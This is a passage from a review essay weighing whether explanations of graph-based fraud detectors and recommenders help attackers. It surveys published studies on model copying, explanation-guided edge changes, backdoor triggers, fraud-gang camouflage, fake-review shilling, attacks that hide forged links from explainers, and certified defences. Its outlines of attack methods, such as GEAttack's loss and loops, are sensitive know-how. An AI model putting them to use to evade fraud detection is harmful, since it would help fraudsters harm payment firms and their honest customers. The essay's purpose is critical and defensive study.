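Each molecule is a small, separate graph that the attacker can see in full, whereas Ana's score depends on a neighbourhood inside one large network, most of which she can't see. To copy the firm's model, an attacker would first need to obtain those ties or infer them, perhaps with the link inference attacks that work on feature explanations. A business partner with many accounts could attempt this, but a customer with one explanation could not.

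The attacker would also need data similar to the firm's. When Ma and colleagues attacked a model trained on one molecule dataset with queries from a very different one, the rank correlation fell to 0.07. The firm would also have to release node rankings, because EGSteal cannot align explanations that list only features.

The extra training examples could also be wrong. In the ring, Ana's record contributes nothing to Elif's score of 3.3, so an attacker might treat Ana as unimportant and remove her. But without Ana, Carla and Ben each have one fewer link, which gives their disputes more weight, and Elif's score rises to 4.1. The attacker would then train the copy to label Elif honest in a network where the real model would flag her.

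Finally, the copy would have to predict how forged links change the real model's output, which is harder than matching that output on ordinary cases. Ma and colleagues didn't use their copies to plan attacks, so their results don't show whether explanations make such attacks more successful, even for molecules.

### Explanation-guided edge changes and plain gradients

Chanda and colleagues used explanations to decide where in a graph to add and remove edges. Their attack is white-box and tries to increase a model's mistakes in general, not to change one person's result. It works as follows:

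1. Run GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for every node, and keep the k most important edges each time.
2. Combine these edges, and call every node they touch important.
3. Add random edges between important nodes of different classes.
4. Delete random edges between important nodes of the same class.

Adding edges between classes mixes their features, so the model finds the classes harder to tell apart. These are the error rates with GNNExplainer and k = 2:

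| Dataset and model | Original graph | Mostly additions | Mostly deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, graph convolutional network | 18.8% | 35.5% | 30.4% |
| CiteSeer, graph convolutional network | 28.3% | 51.7% | 39.6% |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 22.7% | 44.8% | 23.8% |

Adding edges did more damage than deleting them, even though the additions changed the total number of edges by less than 5% and the deletions changed it by far more. With PGExplainer the attack was weaker, and on PubMed it had almost no effect.

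All three datasets are homophilic citation networks, so links between classes are unusual and disruptive. In a payment network where fraudsters already deal mostly with honest customers, adding more such links would probably harm the model less.

Chanda and colleagues define the 5% figure as the difference in the number of edges before and after the attack. Additions and deletions cancel out, so the figure is not an edge budget in the usual sense. An attacker who added 1,000 edges and deleted 1,000 others would have a difference of zero. With twice as many additions as deletions, the total number of changes is three times the reported difference.

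To test whether the explainer helped, the researchers made the same kinds of changes without first selecting important nodes. On Cora, the explanation-guided version caused more errors at every tested ratio of additions to deletions. That shows an advantage over choosing nodes at random, but a white-box attacker could use gradients instead.

Here the evidence is much weaker. Chanda and colleagues compare their error rates with published results for two gradient attacks:

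| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack by Xu and others | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| Meta-Self, by Zügner and others | 32.7% | 46.3% |
| Explanation-guided attack, adjusted | 33.1% | 47.8% |

The adjustment allows for different error rates on the original graphs. But the attacks didn't all target the same type of model. Meta-Self also poisons the training data, while the explanation-guided attack changes the graph after training. The gradient attacks changed 5% of edges, which is a different limit from a 5% difference in the total. On Cora, where the first comparison involves the same type of model, the lead is only 2.1 percentage points. A fair test would run both attacks on the same trained model with the same number of changed edges.

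There is also no obvious reason to expect explanations to do better in such a test. GNNExplainer ignores missing edges, but anyone who can run it on the model can also calculate gradients for those edges. An explainer could still be a useful shortcut, and ATEX-CF shows that the two approaches can complement each other. It takes edges to add from GOttack and edges to delete from the target's neighbourhood, then searches for a small combination that works. But this also requires access to the model. Explanations could make a real difference to people without that access, but neither study tested what those people could do.

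### Using explanations to place a backdoor trigger

*Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021) uses explainers to decide where to put a trigger. In tests that classified whole graphs, the trigger was a densely linked group of nodes. The attacker ran GNNExplainer, replaced the links among either the most or the least important nodes with the trigger, and gave the altered graphs a false label. In tests that classified single nodes, the attacker used GraphLIME to choose which features to alter as the trigger.

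The hope was that a trigger in an unimportant place would be harder to notice. The researchers compared both choices with random placement. One of their datasets contains 995 small networks of Facebook activity from New Orleans, which the model sorts by whether something, such as a rumour, has spread through them. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen output:

| Data and type of GNN | Random place | Most important place | Least important place |
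|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Facebook, GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |
| Molecules, GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Molecules, GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Cora, GAT | 86.0% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| CiteSeer, GAT | 96.4% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

(GIN adds up the neighbours' numbers, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.)

Random placement matched or beat the explainer in four of the six cases. The least important place had a clear advantage only with GraphSAGE, where it raised success by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. It also reduced the GIN model's normal accuracy on the Facebook data by 0.5 points instead of 3.9, a difference of only about 11 test networks.

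Xu and colleagues argue that defenders would be less likely to find a trigger in an unimportant place, but they didn't test this with a detector. Their triggers were also conspicuous. In the Facebook data, a trigger covered about 19 accounts and gave them about 137 links, while an average network had 269 links. The attacker must also be able to add falsely labelled examples to the training data, which would be difficult at a firm whose own investigators assign the labels.

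A follow-up, *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023), examined feature triggers on Cora and CiteSeer. It found that placing triggers in the least important features generally worked better than placing them in the most important ones, sometimes by a large margin. It did not compare either choice with random placement. The attacker needed access to the model's gradients to run the explainer.

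More recent backdoors design and place triggers in other ways. *GRAFT* (2026), an attack on models that check hardware designs, first picks nodes that are central in the graph. It then removes each candidate in turn and uses a copy of the target model to estimate the node's importance. This amounts to a simple explainer that the attacker runs privately, so withholding the firm's explanations would not stop it. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) learn a set of triggers that work across several training methods. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents a backdoor that needs no false labels, which would remove one of the main obstacles to the 2021 attack.

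Explainers can also help defenders. If a trigger determines a prediction, a good explanation should highlight it, unless the attacker has also hidden it from the explainer. *DMGNN* (2024) uses explanations of individual predictions to detect backdoors and reduce their effect.

### When advice and an attack are the same change

A counterfactual explanation and an attack can come from the same calculation. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes this calculation as a search for an altered input that stays close to the original and brings the model's output close to the desired one. CF-GNNExplainer performs a similar search. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular explanation and attack methods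 are equivalent.

Freiesleben separates the two mainly by whether the model's new output is wrong. A model that never made mistakes would still have counterfactuals, because some nearby input would get a different and correct answer. It would have no adversarial examples, because nothing could fool it. (The other difference is that a counterfactual must be the closest such input, while an attack can use any input that is close enough.)

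In his example, a bank rejects a loan application. A counterfactual might tell the applicant that the bank would have accepted her with a higher salary and one fewer loan, which would also make her more able to repay. If the model happens to favour pet owners, she could also get the loan by claiming two more pets than she owns, which would change only what is on her application form.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, turn this into a rule for giving advice. They distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the real outcome it predicts changes. They argue that advice that leads only to acceptance tells people to game the model. Such advice is easy to produce by accident, because models use anything that correlates with the outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*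 (2021) points out that changing a feature that doesn't cause the outcome may change the prediction without changing the outcome.

Social ties make the distinction harder to apply because a forged link can be a real event. Suppose Dev, a fraudster, sends small payments to two accounts that have no disputes and no other contacts. The payments are genuine and the firm records them correctly, but they lower his score from 5.3 to 3.9, and the model stops flagging him.

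| Change | Are the records still true? | Does it change the fact the model is meant to predict? | Is the new output right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant earns more and repays a loan | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| The applicant invents two pets | No | No | Only if she could repay anyway |
| Dev pays two new accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Ana stops sharing the tablet | Yes | No | Yes |

The two criteria classify Ana's case differently. Cutting her tie to Ben is not an attack under Freiesleben's definition, because the model's new answer is correct. But under the standard of König and colleagues, it brings acceptance without improvement, because Ana was already honest and stopped sharing a tablet only to change the model's answer.

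ATEX-CF favours changes that don't greatly alter how many links people have or how closely their contacts are connected. Zhang and colleagues include this preference to make explanations plausible, but it would also make a forged link less conspicuous. They acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other impossible changes, such as a paper citing one written later.

The firm can't use Freiesleben's criterion to decide who should receive a counterfactual, because it would already have to know who is a fraudster. Giving everyone counterfactuals also has drawbacks. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), when people game a model, its predictions become less accurate, the firm has to redesign it, and earlier advice often stops working. The paper finds that advice based on causes substantially reduces the incentive to game the model.

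But that kind of advice wouldn't help Ana. Changing her contacts can't make her more honest, so she needs a way to show the firm that its model is wrong about her.

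## Whether explanations help fraudsters and fake reviewers in practice

The firm could avoid helping Dev by giving no explanations, but then Ana would never learn why it flagged her. Governments and companies often defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would let people "game the system". *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) finds that people who make this argument rarely weigh the harm from gaming against the benefits of disclosure.

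For explanations of relational models, the argument for secrecy needs five premises:

1. The fraudster receives the explanation.
2. It contains something useful that the fraudster didn't already know.
3. The fraudster can create or remove the links it points to.
4. Doing so costs less than it gains.
5. The firm doesn't change its detector in time.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because all five conditions have to be true of the same person. But a few such people are enough, since one organised group can do a lot of damage and sell what it learns to others.

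### Who would receive the explanations

If the firm explains every flag, Dev gets an explanation, but so do many honest customers. *Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026) uses data on about 153,000 accounts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, 0.7% of which belong to phishing scammers. A detector that caught every scammer and wrongly flagged 5% of the other accounts would flag about seven honest ones for each scammer. Withholding explanations would then deny them to about seven honest people for each scammer. However, a scammer might have dozens of accounts and could compare the explanations for all of them.

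The payment firm can disclose part of the explanation, unless the law forbids it to tell suspects anything. Cofone and Strandburg cite Reddit, which published its code but kept one part of its voting system secret from spammers. The firm could tell Ana that a shared device led to the flag, without revealing the threshold or which new contacts would bring her score below it. Dev would learn less from this explanation than from a counterfactual.

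### Fraud gangs that do without explanations

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) simulated gangs that try to hide their existing fraudulent nodes by adding fake ones to a graph. Their attack, MonTi, uses no explanations. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels, and trains a substitute for the real detector. A neural network trained to lower the gang's fraud scores on the substitute then generates the features and links of all the fake nodes at once.

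They tested the attack on 16,488 news articles, 45,900 Yelp reviews and 122,792 medical insurance claims. They limited the number of fake nodes to about 5% of the gang and its direct neighbours, or 20% for the insurance data. The substitute model was an ordinary graph convolutional network. The table shows the share of fraudulent nodes that three specialised fraud detectors missed before and after the attack.

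| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48% → 88% | 56% → 89% | 22% → 41% |
| Yelp spam reviews | 30% → 56% | 59% → 94% | 28% → 30% |
| Insurance fraud | 16% → 19% | 16% → 20% | 16% → 27% |

A gang can therefore do serious damage without explanations, but its success depends heavily on the data and the detector. PC-GNN also missed most of the spam reviews before anyone attacked it.

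Large gangs evaded detection most often. On the fake-news data, CARE-GNN missed 99% of the fraudulent articles after the attack when the gang and its neighbours numbered more than 1,000, compared with 59% when they numbered ten or fewer. But larger gangs could also add more fake nodes, so size alone may not explain the difference.

An explanation would mainly help a gang choose its links. Choi and colleagues provide a rough measure of what that is worth, because they also ran the attack on the fake-news data with random links:

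| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48% | 56% | 22% |
| Random links | 80% | 81% | 39% |
| Random features | 78% | 78% | 26% |
| Full attack | 89% | 90% | 44% |

Choosing the links carefully accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of the increase in missed fraud. Against GAGA, the most robust of the three, the features of the fake nodes mattered far more than their links.

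Knowing more about the detector didn't always help either. When the substitute was the same type of model as the real detector, the attack did better in seven of the nine combinations of data and detector, by up to 8 percentage points. In the other two, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on the Yelp data, it did about 24 points worse.

Explanations might still help a real gang, despite these results. MonTi's attacker can see the whole graph. Few fraudsters can, and explanations might partly make up for what they can't see. The simulated attacker also has unusual freedom to choose links. In the Yelp data, links join reviews by the same person, reviews that gave the same business the same rating, and reviews of the same business from the same month. The author, rating and date of an actual fake review determine all its links, so a fraudster can't add them one at a time. Real firms may also use different detectors,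 since Bahi notes that the models at the top of public rankings are seldom deployed.

### Camouflage in real data

Fraudsters already disguise themselves. In *SCFCRC*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) distinguish feature camouflage, such as copying the style of a genuine review, from relation camouflage, or forming links with honest users. They add that fraudsters usually disguise only some types of link. For example, Dev might pay many honest customers but still share a phone with Ben.

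Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Grad* (unrelated to the explainer of that name) that fraudsters on WeChat Pay, one of the largest online payment platforms, are 83.2% similar to benign users, compared with 41.8% in a standard Amazon dataset. According to the paper, the WeChat Pay fraudsters build up a history of normal-looking transactions and commit only a little fraud, at random times.

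Those figures compare payments with product reviews, so they don't show that camouflage is increasing. Some of the similarity may not be deliberate, because fraudsters also buy groceries and pay rent. Still, the comparison suggests that a detector that does well on Amazon reviews may do much worse on payments.

Kadam (2024), in *Financial Fraud Detection using Jump-Attentive Graph Neural Networks*, writes that camouflage occurs in about 20% of financial fraud cases. Kadam works for the payments firm Vesta and tested a detector on 1.25 million of its clients' transactions, but gives no source or method for the 20%. The paper's one worked example is a new account connected to a group that shares cards and phone numbers and includes a known fraudster. Those connections disguise the account poorly, so the 20% may include cases that other researchers would not call camouflage.

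This evidence can support either side. If fraudsters on WeChat Pay can already imitate honest users so well, explanations may give them little extra help. But people who work that hard to evade a detector would presumably also read any explanation they could get.

### Fake profiles and reviews in recommenders

In a graph-based recommender, each purchase or review is an edge between a user and an item, so anyone with an account can add a false edge by posting a fake review.

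*Shilling* usually means promoting or demoting items with fake user profiles. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) notes that attackers need only users' past ratings, which are typically visible on public pages. *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes three ways to build the profiles. Attackers can follow a simple rule, such as combining popular items with the one they want to promote, calculate which fake interactions would have the most effect, or train a neural network to generate them.

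Researchers continue to improve these attacks without using explanations. In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025), one fake user connected to all the promoted items is enough to make the recommender show them to a chosen person much more often. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack designed to make fake users effective against recommenders other than the one the attacker practised on.

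An attack called H-CARS does use explanations. Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Explanations*, assume that the attacker can request recommendations for any user, together with counterfactual explanations of them. Suppose a site recommends a tent to Elif because she bought boots and a stove. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on the purchase histories they can see, so that it learns rules such as "boots and a stove lead to a tent".
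2. Each counterfactual provides an extra training example. Without the boots and the stove, the tent should not follow.
3. The attacker calculates how the substitute's internal description of the promoted item would have to change for more people to see it.
4. The attacker adds fake users one by one, choosing purchases that push the description in that direction.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on Yelp data and on film ratings by 943 people. The table shows the share of people whose top ten recommendations included a promoted film when fake users made up 5% of the total. The columns differ in how much of the training data was available.

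| Attack | 80% of the data | 30% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| H-CARS | 0.91% | 0.35% |
| RAPU-R | 0.86% | 0.29% |
| DL-Attack | 0.82% | 0.23% |
| Popular items plus the promoted one | 0.26% | 0.10% |

If these percentages are right, an attacker using H-CARS would need about 47 fake users to reach nine real ones, and the closest rival method would reach eight with the same number. (The paper's text gives that difference as 5%, so the table's label, "hit rates multiplied by 100", could be wrong.) With only 0.5% fake users and plenty of data, a rival did slightly better than H-CARS in three of four tests. More data also made a much bigger difference than using H-CARS instead of its closest rival.

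The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the rival attacks received data from the counterfactuals too. Chen and colleagues trained the substitute with and without counterfactuals, and found that counterfactuals made its recommendations more accurate. But they didn't report how many people each version of the attack reached, which a controlled comparison would have to measure.

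No one seems to have made this comparison for fraud detectors either. Chanda and colleagues compared explanation-guided edge changes with unguided ones, but they used citation networks and had full access to the model.

### What gaming costs, and when it becomes improvement

Knowing which link to change helps only someone who can change it. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish signals, which people can influence, from indices, which they can't. Dev's payments are a signal, while the age of his account is an index.

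They also argue that models with many inputs are hard to game, because a person would have to understand how the inputs combine and then change several together. This is a good reply to the general argument for secrecy, but a counterfactual explanation removes much of the difficulty by showing which inputs to change.

Even a feasible change may not be worth making. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a model treats last-minute plane tickets bought with cash as a sign of drug smuggling. A smuggler who knew this could book early with a credit card, but that would leave a trail. If Ben and Dev need their shared phone to commit fraud together, giving it up would disrupt the fraud as well as require them to buy a second phone.

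Economists and computer scientists study such decisions under the name strategic classification. In the model of Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. For a single behaviour, if each unit of change m brings a benefit b, a person's net gain is

gain = b · m − c · m² / 2

where c is how costly the behaviour is to change. The gain is largest at m = b/c.

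Suppose the firm trusts customers more if they receive many payments from established accounts. Honest customers receive 10 a month and fraudsters 5, and the firm then discloses the rule, with b = 6:

| Cost c for honest customers | Cost c for fraudsters | Honest customers' payments afterwards | Fraudsters' payments afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 6 |

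If gaming the rule is equally hard for everyone, the gap between honest customers and fraudsters stays at 5, and the firm only has to raise its threshold. If gaming is easier for fraudsters, the gap disappears and the rule can no longer tell them apart. If it is easier for honest customers, the gap doubles and disclosure makes fraud easier to detect. Björkegren and colleagues also find that manipulation can improve predictions under some conditions.

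Fraud detection probably resembles the second case more often than the third, since a gang with many accounts can create links more easily than Ana can. But a firm can choose signals that are harder to fake. In an experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues found that people could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones. Payments received should similarly be harder to fake than payments sent for a fraudster who works alone, though members of a gang can pay each other.

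Disclosing a factor can also lead to real improvement if that factor causes the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons for saving money in digital accounts. Savings probably help people repay, so the lender benefits too.

Most ties used in fraud detection are evidence of fraud, not a cause of it, so disclosing them mainly encourages fraudsters to imitate honest users. But Cofone and Strandburg also count a strategic change as beneficial if it corrects a model's mistake, as Ana's would.

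### A field experiment that varied disclosure

The Kenyan experiment comes closest to a controlled test of whether disclosure helps people game a model. Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, then offered them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10 at the time) if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. They randomly varied how much participants knew about the classification rule.

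Disclosing the rule reduced the predictive performance of ordinary models by 23% on average. The researchers also built a model that accounts for gaming, based on how hard each behaviour is to change. It trades some accuracy on existing data for better predictions once people respond to the rule. Disclosure reduced its performance by only about 8%.

The first result supports the case for secrecy, because people did use what they learned. The second supports disclosure, because a better model avoided most of the loss. (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) have since given the study the more modest title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.)

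Neither percentage applies directly to the payment firm. The participants learned about a general rule for phone use, but Dev would get an explanation of one decision based on his ties. Professional fraudsters also have far more to gain than $10 and can spend longer looking for weaknesses.

Gaming also happens outside experiments. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a welfare programme in Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Officials as well as applicants exploited the rule, so a firm should also consider what its own staff and partners could do with explanations.

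### Detecting forged links

Many firms keep their rules secret and retrain their models periodically. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this approach sometimes performed poorly, and the model and the behaviour of people gaming it could take a long time to stabilise, or never stabilise. Retraining against fraud also requires newly labelled cases. Bayram and Cordy note that fraudulent accounts typically operate for days or weeks before anyone flags them, if anyone ever does. A forged link may therefore work long enough to be profitable.

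Neighbour filtering is meant to remove the benefit of forged links before the model adds up the neighbours' records. If Dev pays two new accounts to lower his score and the filter ignores them, the firm still flags him.

Deciding which neighbours to ignore is hard. Dev has 3 disputed payments, so a filter that kept only the accounts most similar to his would drop Ben, who has 18, before it dropped the new accounts, which have none. That would help Dev even more. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN learn which neighbours to use, but they still missed 88% and 89% of fake news after MonTi's attack. Choi and colleagues suggest that such filters look for individual disguised nodes and miss the pattern of a whole gang. GAGA, which summarises neighbours in groups, did better on the fake news and Yelp data but worse on insurance claims.

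Bayram and Cordy's method, published in October 2026, checks whether a new account's features fit those of its neighbours. It needs no examples of fraud. It first averages the neighbours' features, reversing the sign of any feature on which linked accounts tend to differ. A small neural network trained on accounts presumed honest then computes

score = Σₕ [ softplus( aₕ + gₕ ) − softplus( aₕ ) ]

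where aₕ is what hidden unit h computes from the account's own features, gₕ is what it computes from the neighbours' average, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. A high score means that the neighbours fit the account. On the Ethereum data, a typical honest account scored 1,046 and a simulated fraudulent one 28.

The method flags accounts with low scores, using a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest ones. These are the shares of simulated fraudsters it caught on the Ethereum data and on data about banned Reddit users:

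| Simulated new account | Ethereum | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent features, random surroundings | 100% | 97.2% |
| Honest-looking features, random surroundings | 100% | 98.2% |
| Fraudulent features, links to the 10 best-connected honest accounts | 96.8% | 88.2% |

It also caught accounts that surrounded themselves with up to 50 decoys. AUC was at least 0.96 for every type of attack in the main tests.

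The tests in the first two rows of the table are easier than they look, because the "surroundings" were random numbers, not the features of real accounts. The third test is more realistic, and the results are still good. But when Bayram and Cordy gradually made the surroundings more convincing, the method caught fewer than half of the fraudsters once the disguised share passed 56% on Ethereum and 58% on Reddit.

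The detector also depends on clean training data. When 10% of the supposedly honest training accounts were fraudulent, it caught only 39% of the Ethereum fraudsters who linked to well-connected accounts. In Yelp's review data, spam reviews match their neighbours about as well as genuine reviews do, so detectors trained on labelled fraud can do better there.

The method would probably also flag honest newcomers who have no contacts yet, because their gₕ is zero and so is their score. A firm that ran the check on people's first day would have many more flags to explain.

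The check is also least suited to the fraudsters that Yang, Cheng and colleagues describe on WeChat Pay. Bayram and Cordy acknowledge that someone who acquires enough genuine connections becomes indistinguishable from an honest user. But building such connections takes time and money, so the check can still make fraud less profitable.

### Why a firm might prefer secrecy anyway

A firm that worries about gaming can hide how its model works or invest in one that is harder to game. Cofone and Strandburg point out that the firm makes this choice in its own interest, which may differ from society's. Secrecy may be cheaper than building a better detector, and it also hides mistakes like the one about Ana, who suffers much of the harm.

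In a later article, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that concerns about gaming and trade secrets can mask such self-interest. They propose a test for when a decision-maker should have to disclose information despite those concerns. Under such a test, the payment firm could not justify withholding explanations just by saying that fraudsters might read them.

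## Attacks that mislead the explanation

The firm's fraud analysts read explanations too. Before freezing an account, an analyst may look at the ties behind the flag to check that it makes sense, which gives people a reason to tamper with the explanation. Dev could forge ties that clear him and try to keep them out of the explanation. If he can't avoid the flag, he could forge ties that make the explanation point to someone else. The firm could also mislead regulators and customers by training its model to produce explanations that hide what it uses.

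### Hiding a forged tie from the explainer

A forged tie that changes a prediction should be fairly easy to find, because explainers look for the ties that affect the prediction. Dev's payments to two new accounts, for example, lower his score to 3.9 and clear him. Deleting either tie would raise his score to 4.4 and restore the flag, so an explanation of why the model cleared him could well include one of them.

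Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, confirmed that GNNExplainer tends to rank forged edges highly, and then designed an attack to prevent this. Their attacker has full access to the model and the explainer, and only adds edges. The attack, GEAttack, looks for an altered table of links A′ that minimises

L_GNN( f(A′, X, v), y′ ) + λ · Σⱼ M_T(v,j) · B(v,j)

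The first term is small when the model gives node v the wrong label y′ that the attacker wants. M_T(v,j) is the importance that GNNExplainer would assign to the edge between v and j after T steps of learning. B is 1 for pairs of nodes that were not linked in the original graph and 0 for the rest, so only new edges add to the penalty. λ sets the weight given to hiding these edges.

The difficulty is that every added edge also changes the explanation. GEAttack therefore uses two loops:

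1. The inner loop starts with random importance scores and imitates GNNExplainer for T steps, each of which is M_t = M_(t−1) − η · ∇L_explainer, where η is the step size. It keeps a record of how the result depends on A′.
2. The outer loop uses this record to estimate how each possible new edge would change the total. It adds the most promising edge and runs the inner loop again, until it has added as many edges as the target originally had.

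Fewer than three steps of imitating the explainer were enough for GEAttack. After adding an edge, GEAttack stops penalizing it, so later additions could make earlier ones more visible in the explanation.

Fan and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of three networks of research papers. In the third, ACM, links join papers by the same author. They then checked the 15 edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest. NDCG in this table is a ranking score that is higher when forged edges are nearer the top, with a maximum of 1:

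| Dataset | Attack | Given the label the attacker wanted | Forged edges in the top 15 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Random edges | 54% | 64% | 0.39 |
| CiteSeer | Nettack | 99% | 66% | 0.38 |
| CiteSeer | GEAttack | 100% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Cora | Random edges | 63% | 55% | 0.34 |
| Cora | Nettack | 100% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Cora | GEAttack | 100% | 65% | 0.36 |
| ACM | Random edges | 64% | 34% | 0.37 |
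| ACM | Nettack | 98% | 44% | 0.47 |
| ACM | GEAttack | 100% | 38% | 0.24 |

GEAttack almost always changes the prediction, but it hides its edges much less well than the paper claims. On Cora and CiteSeer, the difference between its results and those of Nettack, which doesn't try to evade the explainer, is smaller than the variation between runs. On ACM it did lower the forged edges in the explainer's ranking, but most of those that Nettack would have left in the top 15 were still there. It did better against PGExplainer on CiteSeer, where 29% of its edges appeared in the top 15, compared with 41% for Nettack.

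The explainer doesn't detect forged edges well. On Cora, only about two of the 15 edges it listed were forged, so an analyst would need another way to identify them. The analyst would also have to be examining an account that the model had cleared. Fan and colleagues assume that someone has already noticed a problem with the prediction, but fraud teams have little reason to open the files of customers nobody has flagged.

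### Keeping the prediction and changing the reason

An attack can also change the explanation while leaving the flag in place, which matters because analysts review flags. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Facebook user whom a GNN correctly identifies as malicious. An adversary adds connections between this user and some normal users. The GNN still flags the malicious user, but the explainer now attributes the flag to the normal users, and the platform may flag them as well.

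Their attack tries to remove as many edges as possible from the original explanation, subject to four constraints:

- Every edge in the original explanation must stay in the graph. Otherwise the attacker could simply delete them.
- The attacker may add or delete only a set number of edges.
- The distribution of links per node must stay almost the same, so that the changes are hard to notice.
- The model's prediction must still be correct.

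The attacker knows the formula that the explainer minimises and the edges it returned, but not its internal settings. The formula includes the GNN's predictions, so the attacker also needs some access to the GNN. In the more successful of two versions, the attacker estimates how the explainer's importance scores would develop as it learns, and chooses changes that keep the scores of the original edges low.

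The researchers tested three explainers: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, a GNN that selects its own explanation while making a prediction. The table shows the share of edges in the original explanation that disappeared from it. In the Amazon data, explanations had 25 edges and the attacker could change ten edges. For molecules, explanations had ten edges and the attacker could change two.

| Explainer | Amazon products bought together: random changes | Amazon products bought together: attack | Molecules: random changes | Molecules: attack |
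|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 21% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| PGExplainer | 8% | 36% | 45% | 65% |
| GSAT | 12% | 32% | 26% | 70% |

Only one of the six datasets records links between people. Its edges show who interacted with whom in Reddit discussion threads. On this dataset, attacks that changed two edges replaced 48% of the edges in GNNExplainer's explanations and 57% of those in GSAT's, compared with 33% and 27% for random changes.

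Even two random changes to a thread with about 150 edges replaced a third of GNNExplainer's explanation, which is worrying in itself. The changes may not account for all of this, because GNNExplainer can give quite different explanations when run twice on the same graph. Rerunning it on the unaltered threads would show how much of the 48% the attack caused.

A changed explanation isn't necessarily a worse one. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) used artificial graphs in which the correct explanation is known. Their attack, GXAttack, has full access to the model and to PGExplainer. On one set of graphs, it changed fewer than six edges on average and lowered the overlap between PGExplainer's explanation and the correct one from 0.64 to 0.38. Fifteen random changes left the overlap at 0.64, even though they altered PGExplainer's scores more than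 the attack did.

The damage was smaller on the other six sets, with drops of 0.09 to 0.19, and the explanations were often poor to begin with. The predicted class almost never changed, but the predicted probability moved by 9 to 16 percentage points on average. An analyst who kept past scores might notice the shift.

### Comparing several explainers

An attack on one explainer often disrupts others, so running several explainers and trusting only what they agree on offers only limited protection. On the Reddit threads, the changes that Li, Pang and colleagues designed to mislead three explainers also replaced 36% to 55% of the edges chosen by four explainers of other types, compared with 13% to 19% for random changes.

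These figures don't show whether the explainers highlighted the same wrong edges. If they highlighted different ones, the disagreement could warn the analyst of an attack. But Bahi notes that explanations can also vary by method without an attack, so an analyst who investigated every disagreement would have many false alarms.

Checking the graph for signs of tampering didn't work well either, because the altered graphs all scored above 0.95 out of 1 for structural similarity to the originals. Hiding the explainer's formula weakened the attack, but an attacker who guessed a plausible formula still replaced 39% to 46% of the explanatory edges on Reddit.

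### An explainer with a proven guarantee

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, present XGNNCert, which limits what any attack can do as long as it changes few enough edges. It replaces a single explanation with a vote:

1. A hash function, which always gives the same result for the same input, assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of T groups. The tests usually used 70.
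2. XGNNCert builds one graph for each group. It contains the real edges in that group, plus every possible pair from about 30% of the other groups, whether or not those pairs are really linked.
3. The GNN classifies each of the T graphs, and the majority decides the prediction.
4. The explainer runs on the graphs that voted with the majority. An edge gets a vote each time it ranks in the top 30%, and the real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

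The extra pairs in step 2 are the same whatever the real graph looks like. Adding or deleting one real edge therefore affects only one of the T graphs, so M changes can affect at most M of them. Each affected graph can take one vote from the winner and give one to its rival. Ignoring ties, the result is safe if

n(y) − n(b) > 2M  and  n(l) − n(h) > 2M

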